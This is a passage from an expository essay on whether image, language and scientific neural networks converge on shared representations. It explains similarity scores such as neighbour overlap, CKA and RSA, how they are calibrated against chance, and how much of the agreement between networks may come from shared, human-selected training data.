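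Each network processes an input in a series of layers, each with its own representation. Most studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, because nobody knows in advance which layers will agree most. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared all the layers in several pairs of networks and found that the final layers never matched best.

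We can compare two networks' representations by measuring how far apart inputs are within each network and checking whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. The numbers themselves can't be compared one by one, because one network may use 768 numbers per input and another 3,200, and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. Three scores measure how well the distances agree, each in a different way.

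*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* takes each input in turn, finds the $k$ inputs closest to it in each network, and calculates what fraction of the two lists match. The score is the average over all $n$ inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in network A. Suppose two very simple networks represent each of five inputs by a single number:

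| | Robin | Penguin | Seal | Taxi | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Text network | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

With $k=1$, every input except the penguin has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The penguin's nearest neighbour is the seal in the image network, perhaps because both photographs show ice, and the robin in the text network. Four of the five neighbours match, so the score is 0.8. With $k=2$, the penguin's neighbours are the robin and the seal in both networks. The other four inputs also have the same two neighbours in both, so the score is 1.

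*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) depends on how far apart the inputs are, and not just on which are closest. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit of network A, and let $Y$ be the same for network B. After subtracting the average from every column, the most common version is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when the units of A tend to rise and fall together with the units of B. If each representation is a single number, CKA is just the squared correlation. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant makes no difference. Directions along which the inputs vary a lot count for much more than directions along which they vary a little.

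*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if both networks rank the pairs in the same order from most to least similar.

For the five inputs above, CKA is 0.97 and RSA is 0.95. Both are high because both networks separate animals widely from vehicles, and the difference in how they represent the penguin barely affects either score.

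Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, worked out how such criteria relate. If two networks agree on all distances, up to a change of scale, they must agree on the order of the distances and therefore on every set of neighbours. The reverse is not true. If one network's distances are an unevenly stretched version of the other's but keep the same order, every neighbour matches, yet CKA can be close to zero.

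### Chance, ceilings and fineness

A raw score means little until we know what two unrelated representations would get. Two lists of $k$ neighbours drawn at random from the other $n-1$ inputs share, on average, a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their entries. This is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. In the five-input example it is 0.25 for one neighbour and 0.5 for two, so the perfect score at $k=2$ is weaker evidence of agreement than it seemed.

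The CKA score expected by chance depends on the networks being compared. Shi and colleagues give the expected score for randomly paired inputs as roughly the effective number of dimensions that the representations occupy, divided by the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.10 if both networks spread them evenly over 100 dimensions, and about 0.49 if they spread them over 500. Wider networks can therefore score higher without having more in common. Deeper networks can too, because a search over more pairs of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance, and comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one involves 768 pairs.

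Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any bounded score:

1. Compute the score $s$, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random image, and repeat the whole computation, including the search. Do this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the resulting scores exceed.
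4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$.

The calibrated score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A score of 1 is not a realistic target, since even two separately trained image networks don't agree perfectly about images. A researcher can find a more realistic ceiling by scoring two image networks against each other, and two text networks against each other, on the same inputs.

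The last choice is how fine the comparison should be. For neighbour overlap, this depends on the ratio of $k$ to $n$. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the collection, while ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%. Two networks could agree on the nearest 1% just by sorting inputs into the same broad categories, so a thorough test uses several ratios.

### The original result and its missing ceiling

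Huh and colleagues measured convergence between image and language models on 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia, using neighbour overlap with $k=10$. They found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of image networks. Better image networks also matched language models more closely. They inferred that both kinds of network were approaching the same representation as they improved.

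The highest overlap was only about 0.16. They left open whether this indicated strong agreement obscured by noise, or weak agreement with major differences to explain. Herbst and colleagues' measurements on the same Wikipedia data help answer this. Their image networks overlapped with each other by up to 0.54, and two text networks by about 0.5. The two networks in CLIP, which OpenAI trained jointly to match images with captions, overlapped by 0.20. So 0.16 is far above chance and not much below what joint training achieved in CLIP, but it is only about a third of what two networks with the same modality can reach.

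Captions could account for some of the gap because they usually leave out most of what is in a photograph. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model summarise very detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Agreement between the text and image networks rose as the captions became denser. This fits their view that differences in the information available to the two networks limit their agreement, but the test doesn't show whether sufficiently detailed captions would close the gap.

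### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. Before calibration, CKA rose steadily with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase with model size. Other scores that depend on the overall arrangement of the inputs also lost most of their trend, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

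Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between nearby inputs, and found no agreement after calibration. The networks agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours were. They therefore proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on shared neighbourhood relations. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić sums this up as "who is near whom". The Aristotelian hypothesis is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, which implies it.

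The evidence that neighbours agree seems solid for this collection of images, but the evidence against global convergence is less solid. A correlation of 0.45 is not zero, and Shi and colleagues found a problem with calibrating the best match over all layers. The threshold $\tau$ depends mostly on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that match best. If larger models also have layers with more effective dimensions, the threshold can rise faster than the score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its original direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

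Another possibility is that wider networks really are more alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) models a representation as a weighted sum of attributes. "Penguin", for example, combines directions for attributes such as "bird", "swims" and "black and white". A network with more dimensions can keep these directions further apart, so they interfere less, and the similarities between its representations depend more on the attributes and less on arbitrary details of its design. If this is right, some of the apparent inflation from width is real agreement.

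The same model could explain Gröger and colleagues' main finding. If two networks recognise the same attributes but weight them differently, inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in both networks, but the exact distances will differ. Bangachev and colleagues also predicted that words which appear more often in training data would have more consistent representations, because the networks have more evidence about them. They found this pattern across many pairs of text models. Neighbour agreement could therefore be a sign of shared attributes, which would make it more relevant to shared abstractions than a match in overall geometry.

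### Larger collections and finer comparisons

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement would hold in a larger collection. They kept the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours among many more images and captions, first a million from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web. With $k=10$, the share of neighbours that matched between DINOv2, a widely used image network, and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

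A large collection doesn't always make the score collapse. The overlap held up much better when Koepke and colleagues compared networks with the same modality. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA shared 59% to 62% of their nearest neighbours as the researchers added captions, up to a million. This is an easy test, because networks from the same family share most of their training recipe. DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP don't, but their overlap was also much more stable. The overlap between images and text still collapsed when the researchers chose the best layers again for each collection, used other models, or replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words.

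They explain the collapse with an example about cars. If a collection contains only a few cars, each car's nearest neighbours in both networks will be the other cars, because nothing else is close. In a collection with thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour in the image network may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour in the text network is a caption that names the same model. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they no longer match.

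When Koepke and colleagues increased $k$ in proportion to the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap between images and text stayed about the same. The link between language models' capability and their agreement with DINOv2 also depended on the ratio of $k$ to collection size. Among a million pairs, stronger models agreed better with DINOv2 on the nearest 1%, but no longer did so on the ten nearest neighbors.

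### Two meanings of "local"

Gröger and colleagues conclude that local agreement survives, and Koepke and colleagues that it collapses, but they use "local" to mean different things. In a collection of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and Koepke and colleagues also find stable agreement in that range. Gröger and colleagues call this agreement local because it concerns each input's neighbours rather than the whole arrangement. Koepke and colleagues call it coarse because the nearest 1% of a varied collection mostly reflects broad categories, and in a collection of 15 million images it would include 150,000 of them.

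The measurements are therefore compatible, because image and text networks agree on which things belong to the same broad neighbourhood but mostly disagree about the closest matches within it. Shi and colleagues reach a similar view mathematically. When $k$ is fixed, a larger collection shrinks each neighbourhood, so at least part of the fall in overlap comes from making the comparison finer. The fall still reflects real disagreement, since networks that shared one representation would agree however fine the comparison was.

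Neighbour overlap can exaggerate disagreement because it relies on each image having one caption and each caption having one image. Koepke and colleagues used a collection with a dozen generated images for every caption, and added the extra images gradually. The overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because an image's nearest neighbours were other images of the same caption, while each caption's nearest neighbours were different captions. CKA and RSA hardly changed. A fall in overlap is therefore more convincing evidence of disagreement when another kind of score supports it.

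Koepke and colleagues provide some of that support with ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They wrote detailed captions for the photographs with a language model, calibrated every score, and compared the agreement between images and text with the agreement between image networks:

| Score | Image–text agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
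| RSA over all pairs of images | 51–58% |
| RSA over pairs within the same class | 77–85% |

The large gap between CKA and RSA is the main result. CKA mostly reflects the few directions along which inputs vary most, while RSA gives every pair of inputs the same weight. To check that this difference explained the gap, the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each network and recomputed RSA. Agreement between image and text networks was 0.75 and fell to 0.55 as they restored the weaker directions. Pairs of image networks and pairs of text networks still agreed after this, so the weaker directions aren't just noise.

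Koepke and colleagues describe this as shared coarse structure with different fine structure. That is a fair summary of the results on neighbours, but it is too simple for the results on distances. In the last row of the table, agreement on how to order photographs within a single class, such as one breed of dog, comes closer to its ceiling than agreement on how to order the whole collection, even though ordering within a class is the finer task. Much of the disagreement seems to concern how photographs from different classes compare, beyond the few strongest distinctions.

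These experiments also extend Huh and colleagues' test of caption density. Longer captions again improved agreement, but it levelled off at between 100 and 250 words, still well below the ceiling. The detail missing from ordinary captions therefore explains part of the gap, but apparently not all of it. But even a description of several paragraphs leaves out a lot of visual information, so the remaining gap could come from these omissions as well as from how the networks organise what they receive.

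### Whether stronger models still agree more

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models agree more as they become more capable, so low agreement today would matter less if it were rising. Koepke and colleagues tested whether it is, using 55 language models, including many released after the original study. They used the original Wikipedia pairs and measured capability with tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and logic. The newer models agreed with DINOv2 less than expected from the original trend, and agreement seemed to have levelled off.

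Herbst and colleagues found that the correlation between a language model's test scores and its agreement with an image network depends a lot on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with careful descriptions written by people. When they shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, it was still 0.59, so accuracy and relevance seem to matter more than length. The correlation was about as strong for a test of science questions but absent for a test of mathematical problems, which makes sense if photographs and text share more information about the everyday world than about arithmetic.

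This restores the trend, but only for coarse agreement, because Herbst and colleagues also looked at ten neighbours among 1,024. On the better captions, the best pairs of separately trained image and text models had an overlap of just over 0.3, which is more than CLIP achieved but well below the 0.5 or so for pairs with the same modality. A more recent model trained on images and text together reached 0.45 on DOCCI, so the captions allow more agreement than separately trained networks currently show. We can't tell from these data whether further progress will close the gap, since a correlation across existing models is compatible with a limit that none of them has reached.

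### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling the captions shows how much agreement unrelated inputs would produce, but not how much two networks would agree before they had learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested this by comparing 14 language models with untrained versions of the same models, whose internal settings were still random, on the same 800 reasoning problems. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

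This is possible because all the models have the same basic design and receive the same text. Even a random network tends to give similar texts similar representations, so two random networks can share an arrangement that comes from their input. Training then makes their representations less alike as each network develops its own way of processing the text.

Calibration by shuffling would not remove this kind of similarity. Shuffling one network's inputs breaks the link between the two sets of texts, so the agreement inherited from the texts disappears along with any that comes from learning. Both therefore count as agreement above chance. To find out how much learning contributes, we need to compare the trained networks with the same networks before training.

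The size of the difference is uncertain because the result depends heavily on which layers we compare. In the same trained models, CKA was 0.875 in layers before the point where a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. The finding also concerns only text models. An untrained image network and an untrained text network receive very different kinds of input, so their inputs give them much less in common. The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a high score between two language models as evidence that they have *learned* the same abstractions.

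### What a score can show about shared abstractions

A score well above chance and close to its ceiling shows that two networks arrange a particular set of inputs in much the same way. This is evidence that they distinguish the same things at the level of detail we tested, but not that they share any particular abstraction.

Suppose two networks each represent photographs of animals and objects with two features. In both networks, one feature is whether the thing is alive, and its standard deviation is three times that of the other feature. The other feature is whether the thing is dangerous in the first network and whether it is red in the second. If all three properties are independent, the CKA between the networks is $81/82$, or about 0.99. Someone who concluded from this score that the second network had a concept of danger would be wrong.

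A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose instead that both networks have a feature for danger, but it is the weak one, and their strong features are unrelated. CKA is now $1/82$, or about 0.01, even though we could read off danger exactly from either network. This matters for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis because the translation theorem guarantees only that one learner's latent is *some* function of the other's, not that the latent takes up much of either representation or that the two representations have similar geometry. The gap between image and text networks therefore counts against the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, which is about whole representations, much more than against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

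To test for a particular abstraction, we would need to choose inputs that differ in the relevant way and check whether each network distinguishes them. Even that would not show that a network uses the distinction. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal activity whether the model would answer a problem correctly, and the classifier also worked slightly better than guessing on other models. But removing this information from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. Networks can also agree because they fail in the same way. Usama and Chang found that, except in mathematics, the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved.

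We also can't infer from a score why two networks agree. Image and text models both learn from the internet, where people have chosen what to photograph and what to write about. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect such overlapping data to produce agreement on broad categories. Defenders of unconditional convergence would expect the same agreement because they think the categories exist in the world. Both explanations fit all the measurements so far, and only comparing networks trained on different data could distinguish them.

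## Checking the data: how much convergence comes from a shared training distribution

Even Wentworth's hypothesis allows for some dependence on data, since it requires learners to interact with mostly the same environment. But "the same environment" can mean several things, and most of the networks researchers have compared have far more in common than the world their data comes from.

### Three meanings of "the same environment"

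Two learners share a **physical world** if the same laws govern everything they observe. An astronomer in another galaxy shares this much with us.

Learners who live in the same physical world share a **part of the world** if they also observe the same sorts of things. Harwood's islander and a programmer live in the same physical world, but they don't share the part that contains computers, because the islander has never encountered one.

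Two learners share **records** if they learn from the same collection of data, or from collections that the same process selected. If we split the photographs on a social network at random and train one neural network on each half, the two models are trained on no photographs in common. They still share records, because people chose what to photograph in the same way for both halves. Sharing records comes close to guaranteeing the translation theorem's premise that both learners assign the same probabilities to the observables.

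We can learn more from two learners' agreement when they share less. An abstraction used by learners that share only a physical world probably comes from the physics or from the demands of prediction. It could also come from whoever made the records if the learners share records.

Suppose people photograph a scene only if the view is beautiful or a friend is in it. In the world, these two things are independent and each is true of half of all scenes. The quarter of scenes with neither are never photographed. A photograph without a friend therefore always has a beautiful view, while a photograph with a friend has one only half the time. In the photographs, knowing whether a friend is present gives a learner 0.25 bits of information about the view, although in the world it gives none. Any capable image network would learn this pattern, and so would a language model trained on accurate captions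 of the same photographs. The two would agree, and making them larger wouldn't remove the pattern, because it is in their data.

The proof by Huh and colleagues shows that two learners match if they see the same events at the same frequencies, whether nature or a photographer set those frequencies. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis that allows for this, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations, including the photographer when the observations are photographs.

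In a simulation, the simulator produces the shared training data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes networks that learned to predict what would happen next in five simulated control tasks. They began with different ways of encoding images, and several became more alike as they trained. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that they recovered objective physical laws.

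So agreement alone does not show that models have converged on a shared reality, because shared human records would produce the same agreement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds a common geometric structure in 44 image and language networks and concludes that models "do converge to a shared reality". That may be true, but it does not follow from the common structure alone.

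### Models of matter

Scientific models partly avoid this problem, because people don't compose molecules to look good, as they do photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input. Others read a molecule as a string of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol, or a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The researchers also included three general-purpose language models. They took up to 50,000 structures from each of several datasets, recorded each model's last internal layer, and used several similarity scores to compare the results.

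Very different kinds of model agreed substantially. Models that read strings partly matched models that use atomic positions, which makes sense because the string specifies which atoms are bonded, and the small molecules in this test were all close to their most stable shapes. Protein models that read sequences matched those that read structures nearly twice as well as the best pairs of string and position models did for small molecules. The language models also agreed well with the string-based chemistry models when given strings, but produced something close to noise when given lists of atomic coordinates, plausibly because the internet contains many more chemical strings than coordinate lists.

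Edamadaka and colleagues also tested how accurately the materials models predicted the energies of 1,000 structures from OMat24, a collection of over 100 million inorganic materials. The more accurate a model was, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Huh and colleagues saw the same pattern in image and language models. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

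But the models' training data could also produce this trend. UMA's training data includes OMat24. Another model trained on OMat24 has more data in common with UMA and should also do better on a test drawn from that dataset. The trend also appears within families of models that share a training set and differ mainly in size, so data can't be the whole explanation. But some of the families that approach UMA were also trained on OMat24.

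Edamadaka and colleagues compared models on OMat24 and found that their similarity depended more on the training set than on the architecture, the internal design of the network. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to a model with a different architecture, EquiformerV2, trained on the same data than to another eSEN model trained on a different collection of materials. The less accurate models also tended to disagree with one another on these familiar inputs, as if each had learned its own poor solution.

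One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them quite differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it found a narrow solution that works for this kind of molecule and not much else, and they point out that Orb V3, the model the others resemble, does much better on a more varied test. I think the training data matter at least as much. MACE-OFF learned from small molecules, while most of the other models that use atomic positions learned from materials. A related model with a very similar design, trained on materials, ended up with representations far from MACE-OFF's and closer to those of the other materials models.

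These models learn from energies calculated with density functional theory, a family of approximate quantum-mechanical methods, rather than directly from nature. Most of the materials models learned from closely related versions of one approximation, PBE, while MACE-OFF learned from a different kind. If PBE makes a systematic error, models trained on it should learn that error and agree on it. Human choices, such as which approximation to use, can therefore affect the data even when the subject has nothing to do with people.

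### Agreement through shared ignorance

The pattern was different for unfamiliar inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models structures from OMol25, which includes much larger and more complex molecules than most of the models had trained on. The models performed poorly on these structures and now grouped by architecture instead of training set, and nearly all of them contained almost the same information.

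To find out whether two models contain the same information, the researchers used a score called *information imbalance*. For each input, we find its nearest neighbour in model A, then see how that neighbour ranks among all the inputs by closeness in model B. With $N$ inputs, the score is approximately

$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean the average rank in B of A's nearest neighbours. It is close to 0 if those neighbours are also near in B, and about 1 if their ranks in B are random. If it is close to 0 in both directions, each model contains what the other does.

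On the unfamiliar molecules, the information imbalance was low in both directions for most pairs of models. A score that compares all distances at once also showed higher agreement than on familiar materials, but one that compares only the 25 nearest neighbours showed lower agreement. These results are compatible because if a molecule's nearest neighbour in model A ranks 500th out of 50,000 in model B, the information imbalance is only 0.02, but that neighbour is far outside B's top 25. The models seem to share a broad arrangement of the molecules but differ on which ones are closest to each other.

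It may seem odd that models agree more about inputs they understand less. Suppose molecules vary in size, shape and charge, and that the three properties are independent and equally variable. Here are the CKA scores for two models at different stages of learning:

| What model A represents | What model B represents | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Size | 1 |
| Size and shape | Size and charge | 0.5 |
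| Size, shape and charge | Size, shape and charge | 1 |

In the first row, the models agree perfectly because both have missed the same two properties. Agreement falls by half when each learns something new, and returns to 1 only when both have learned everything. A high score can therefore come from what both models have learned or from what both have missed, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Untrained networks are an extreme case. Usama and Chang found that their untrained language models were more alike than the trained ones.

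Bangachev and colleagues argue that we can hardly expect any "non-trivial alignment" when test inputs are very different from the training data. The results on OMol25 fit this if agreement on easy properties counts as trivial. The models agreed a lot, but it seems they agreed on easy properties that a model can detect without having learned much about large molecules. Their architectures would then largely determine which easy properties they represent, which would explain why the models grouped by architecture.

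Edamadaka and colleagues rely mainly on the models' poor predictions to infer that the shared representation contains little information. Their estimate of the smallest number of dimensions that could describe each model's representations doesn't show a collapse, since it was about 10 for both OMat24 and OMol25. That doesn't rule out a collapse, because representing the more complex molecules properly might take many more than 10. Architecture also doesn't always replace training data as the main influence on which models agree when the inputs are unfamiliar. On a set of small molecules that were also unfamiliar to the materials models, models with the same training data still nearly always contained the same information, while models with different data often had little in common.

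Researchers who use agreement between two learners as evidence of shared abstractions should also test how well both make predictions about the same inputs. If both do badly, a high agreement score is weak evidence of what either has learned.

### One design, three kinds of image

The models of matter differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to isolate the effect of their data. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, changed only the data. They trained three copies of one version of DINOv3, an image network from Meta that learns without labels. Each copy had 300 million adjustable parameters and trained from scratch, for the same number of steps, on 10 million images:

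- ordinary pictures from the web and street views, which the researchers call "human-centric";
- satellite images in which each pixel covers about 0.6 metres of ground;
- microscope images of cells stained with fluorescent dyes.

The researchers compared each network with human brains. Eight people had looked at thousands of photographs of natural scenes in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow to show where the brain is active. Another four had looked at photographs of objects while a machine recorded the magnetic fields their brains produced, which shows when activity occurs. For each brain area, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts its activity from the network's activity, then tested the formula on other images. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the *encoding score*. They also checked whether the network's early and late layers matched areas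 that are early and late in the brain's processing.

Training made all three networks more like the brain on every measure, including the two trained only on images of cells or satellite images. This is some of the best evidence that learners with very different data can converge. But the network trained on ordinary pictures was significantly more brain-like than the other two on every measure and in every brain area the researchers examined. The difference appeared both in V1, the first cortical area to process vision, and in a frontal area that does much more abstract work.

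Raugel and colleagues suggest that simple image statistics, which are similar in many environments, are enough to produce the early stages of vision. Their measurements of a much larger DINOv3 network, trained on ordinary images, fit this idea. The network came to resemble early visual areas quickly, but needed far more training to resemble the front of the brain. Across 15 areas, the training time needed correlated at 0.91 with the area's distance from V1. So a network may need little training on almost any images to learn edges and textures, while more abstract concepts could depend on seeing many images of the right kind.

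The experiment leaves three other explanations open for the advantage of ordinary pictures.

The people in the scanner looked at ordinary photographs, so only one of the three networks was tested on familiar inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues' results show that whether inputs are familiar can change which models agree. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest recording brain activity while people look at other kinds of image.

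They also don't show whether the advantage comes from simple properties like colour and texture or from the objects and situations in the pictures. If it comes from colour, it is little evidence of shared concepts.

Finally, images of cells and satellite views differ from street scenes in scale and viewpoint as well as in who selected them. The three networks were trained on largely different parts of the same physical world. The experiment therefore shows that data matter, but it can't separate the effect of human selection from the effect of differences in what the images show.

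### What narrow data leave out

Other experiments have varied the photographs but kept to human-scale subjects. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compares versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained to classify general images, places or faces. The versions trained on a wide range of images predicted activity in specialised visual areas of the brain better than the one trained only on faces.

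A large dataset can also have gaps. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network trained on ImageNet that developed units for faces, scenes and words, but very few for bodies, although the human brain has extensive areas for bodies. The paper suggests that ImageNet may not include enough variety in how people pose and interact. This possible explanation is easy to test by adding pictures of bodies and retraining the same network.

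A learner doesn't always need examples of a category to develop something that responds to it. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, networks learned to predict how specialised brain areas respond to images. When the researchers removed an area's preferred category from the training images, the network usually still responded more strongly to that category than to others. So the features that pick out faces, for example, may also be useful for describing many other things. However, the networks learned from the brain responses of people who had seen plenty of faces, so the missing experience could have reached them indirectly.

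### When changing the dataset changes little

The strongest evidence against a large effect of data comes from Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They gave 162 image networks the same 22,248 photographs of objects and broke down the similarities between each network's representations of the photographs into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for all the animals and another for everything red. They measured how reliably each dimension reappeared in other networks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, compared with a typical ceiling of 0.84 for repeated analyses of a single network.

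Changing the training set made little difference to the networks' average scores. Six networks trained on standard ImageNet had about the same average score as six similar networks trained on a much larger version. Seven CLIP networks with the same design, each trained on a different huge collection of images and captions from the web, had more similar average scores than seven networks picked at random. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice, including training data, accounts for the shared dimensions.

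I think this shows that it doesn't matter much *which* collection of internet photographs a network learns from. All the collections in these two comparisons sample what people photograph and put online, so the networks still shared data in the broad sense. The first comparison also had only 12 networks, too few to rule out a modest effect. Mahner and colleagues note that their networks are biased towards tasks that people find useful.

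Studies that compare networks with brains sometimes reach a different conclusion about data. Mahner and colleagues took most of their networks from a large 2024 comparison by Conwell and colleagues. They cite it among work showing that training data and objectives often matter more than architecture for how well a network matches brains and behaviour. The two findings needn't conflict, because whether a dimension reappears in other networks is a different question from whether a network resembles a brain.

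Language models show why comparisons of this kind need care. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that read text in one direction had higher CKA scores with each other than with a model that reads in both directions. By this measure, architecture predicted agreement better than the source of the data did, though neighbour overlap didn't separate the two kinds of model. But because large language models learn from broadly similar text, their data can't explain much about how they differ, and it could still explain why they agree.

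Mahner and colleagues have one result that is hard to explain by human records alone. Networks with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, which don't learn to see from human records. The correlation across networks was 0.74. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found something similar in people: dimensions shared by many networks matched human brain activity better than dimensions specific to one network. Mahner and colleagues suggest that shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself, which is probably partly right. But macaques have eyes much like ours and live at our scale, and the experiment tested them on photographs of objects taken by people. The result suggests that learners can converge without sharing records if they share a part of the world and a way of seeing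 it.

### The argument from the human origin of data

Some critics of the convergence hypotheses argue that today's models agree mainly because people made their data. An image network learns about cars from pictures that people took, and a language model learns about them from what people wrote. On this view, the two networks share the way people photograph and describe cars. The critics compare this to a basin, where water runs to the same low point from wherever it starts. Networks with different designs learn similar abstractions because human data, the human scale of what the data describe, and similar learning methods all push them in one direction. A network trained on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might learn different ones.

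Defenders of convergence can reasonably reply that they expect it as training data become more varied, not from a network trained on one narrow dataset. If we pooled photographs, satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else, they argue, capable learners should arrive at one representation. Some evidence supports this. Networks trained on the broad image collections were more brain-like than those trained on faces, and UMA, the model that other materials models came to resemble, had one of the most varied training sets.

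The critics answer that even a pool of all available data contains only what people have measured. People decided where to point the satellite and how fine its images should be. A camera records the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and a medical scan reflects what doctors want to diagnose. Adding more of these datasets broadens what the learner sees, but the data still reflect human choices. The critics also argue from physics that descriptions at different scales may not fit together into a single one.

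I think the point about instruments is true, but it doesn't show that every pattern in the records comes from selection. An instrument determines which facts get recorded, and that selection can create false patterns, as in the example of friends and beautiful views. However, the location of a river doesn't depend on what people choose to photograph by satellite. If instruments with very different designs reveal the same pattern, it is more likely to come from the world.

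The critics' argument could also become impossible to test. Every dataset we could use comes from an instrument that somebody built. If that is enough to dismiss any agreement between learners, no result could count in favour of convergence. Harwood raised the reverse problem, that defenders could dismiss any disagreement. The testable version of the critics' argument is that agreement should fall as data collection methods become more different, even when the data describe the same things.

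Pooling is also a flawed test, because two networks that learn from the same pool of everything share all their records, and both sides would expect them to agree. To test the defenders' prediction, we need two varied pools selected by different processes.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

We could do this with photographs of a few large cities. One collection would contain pictures that people chose to take. Another would come from cameras that take pictures at random times, from random places and in random directions. The cameras themselves would be the same in both cases, so that the networks differed in their records and not in their senses. We would then train networks with the same design and objective and compare four kinds of pair:

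| Pair of networks | What they share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Same human collection, different random starting points | The same images | Ceiling |
| Two separate human collections | How people select images | Effect of having different images |
| Human collection and random cameras | The cities, but not how images were selected | Effect of human selection |
| Random cameras in the cities and random cameras in a forest | The physical world | Effect of seeing different things |

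The third pair matters most. If agreement comes from the world, this pair's agreement should approach that between the two human collections as the networks and collections grow, but if human selection produces much of it, a gap should remain at any size. We would have to test each pair on both kinds of images and check that both networks perform well on them. Otherwise, the scores might only reflect whether the networks had been trained on the test images, or what both had failed to learn. Scoring the same networks before training would show how much of the agreement comes from their shared design.

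Some suitable data already exist. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* mentions recordings from cameras worn on infants' heads, which capture whatever the child faces. Infants look at what interests them, so the recordings aren't random, but nobody composed the images for other people to see.

How much convergence comes from shared data may well differ from one abstraction to another. Both kinds of network would probably learn edges, surfaces and cars, since a random camera in a city would almost inevitably record them. Only the networks trained on human pictures would learn that a photograph without a friend in it usually shows a good view. It would therefore be worth testing individual abstractions as well as calculating an overall score, especially for concepts such as beauty, which may affect whether someone takes a photograph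 at all.

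## Checking the task: whether different objectives lead to different abstractions

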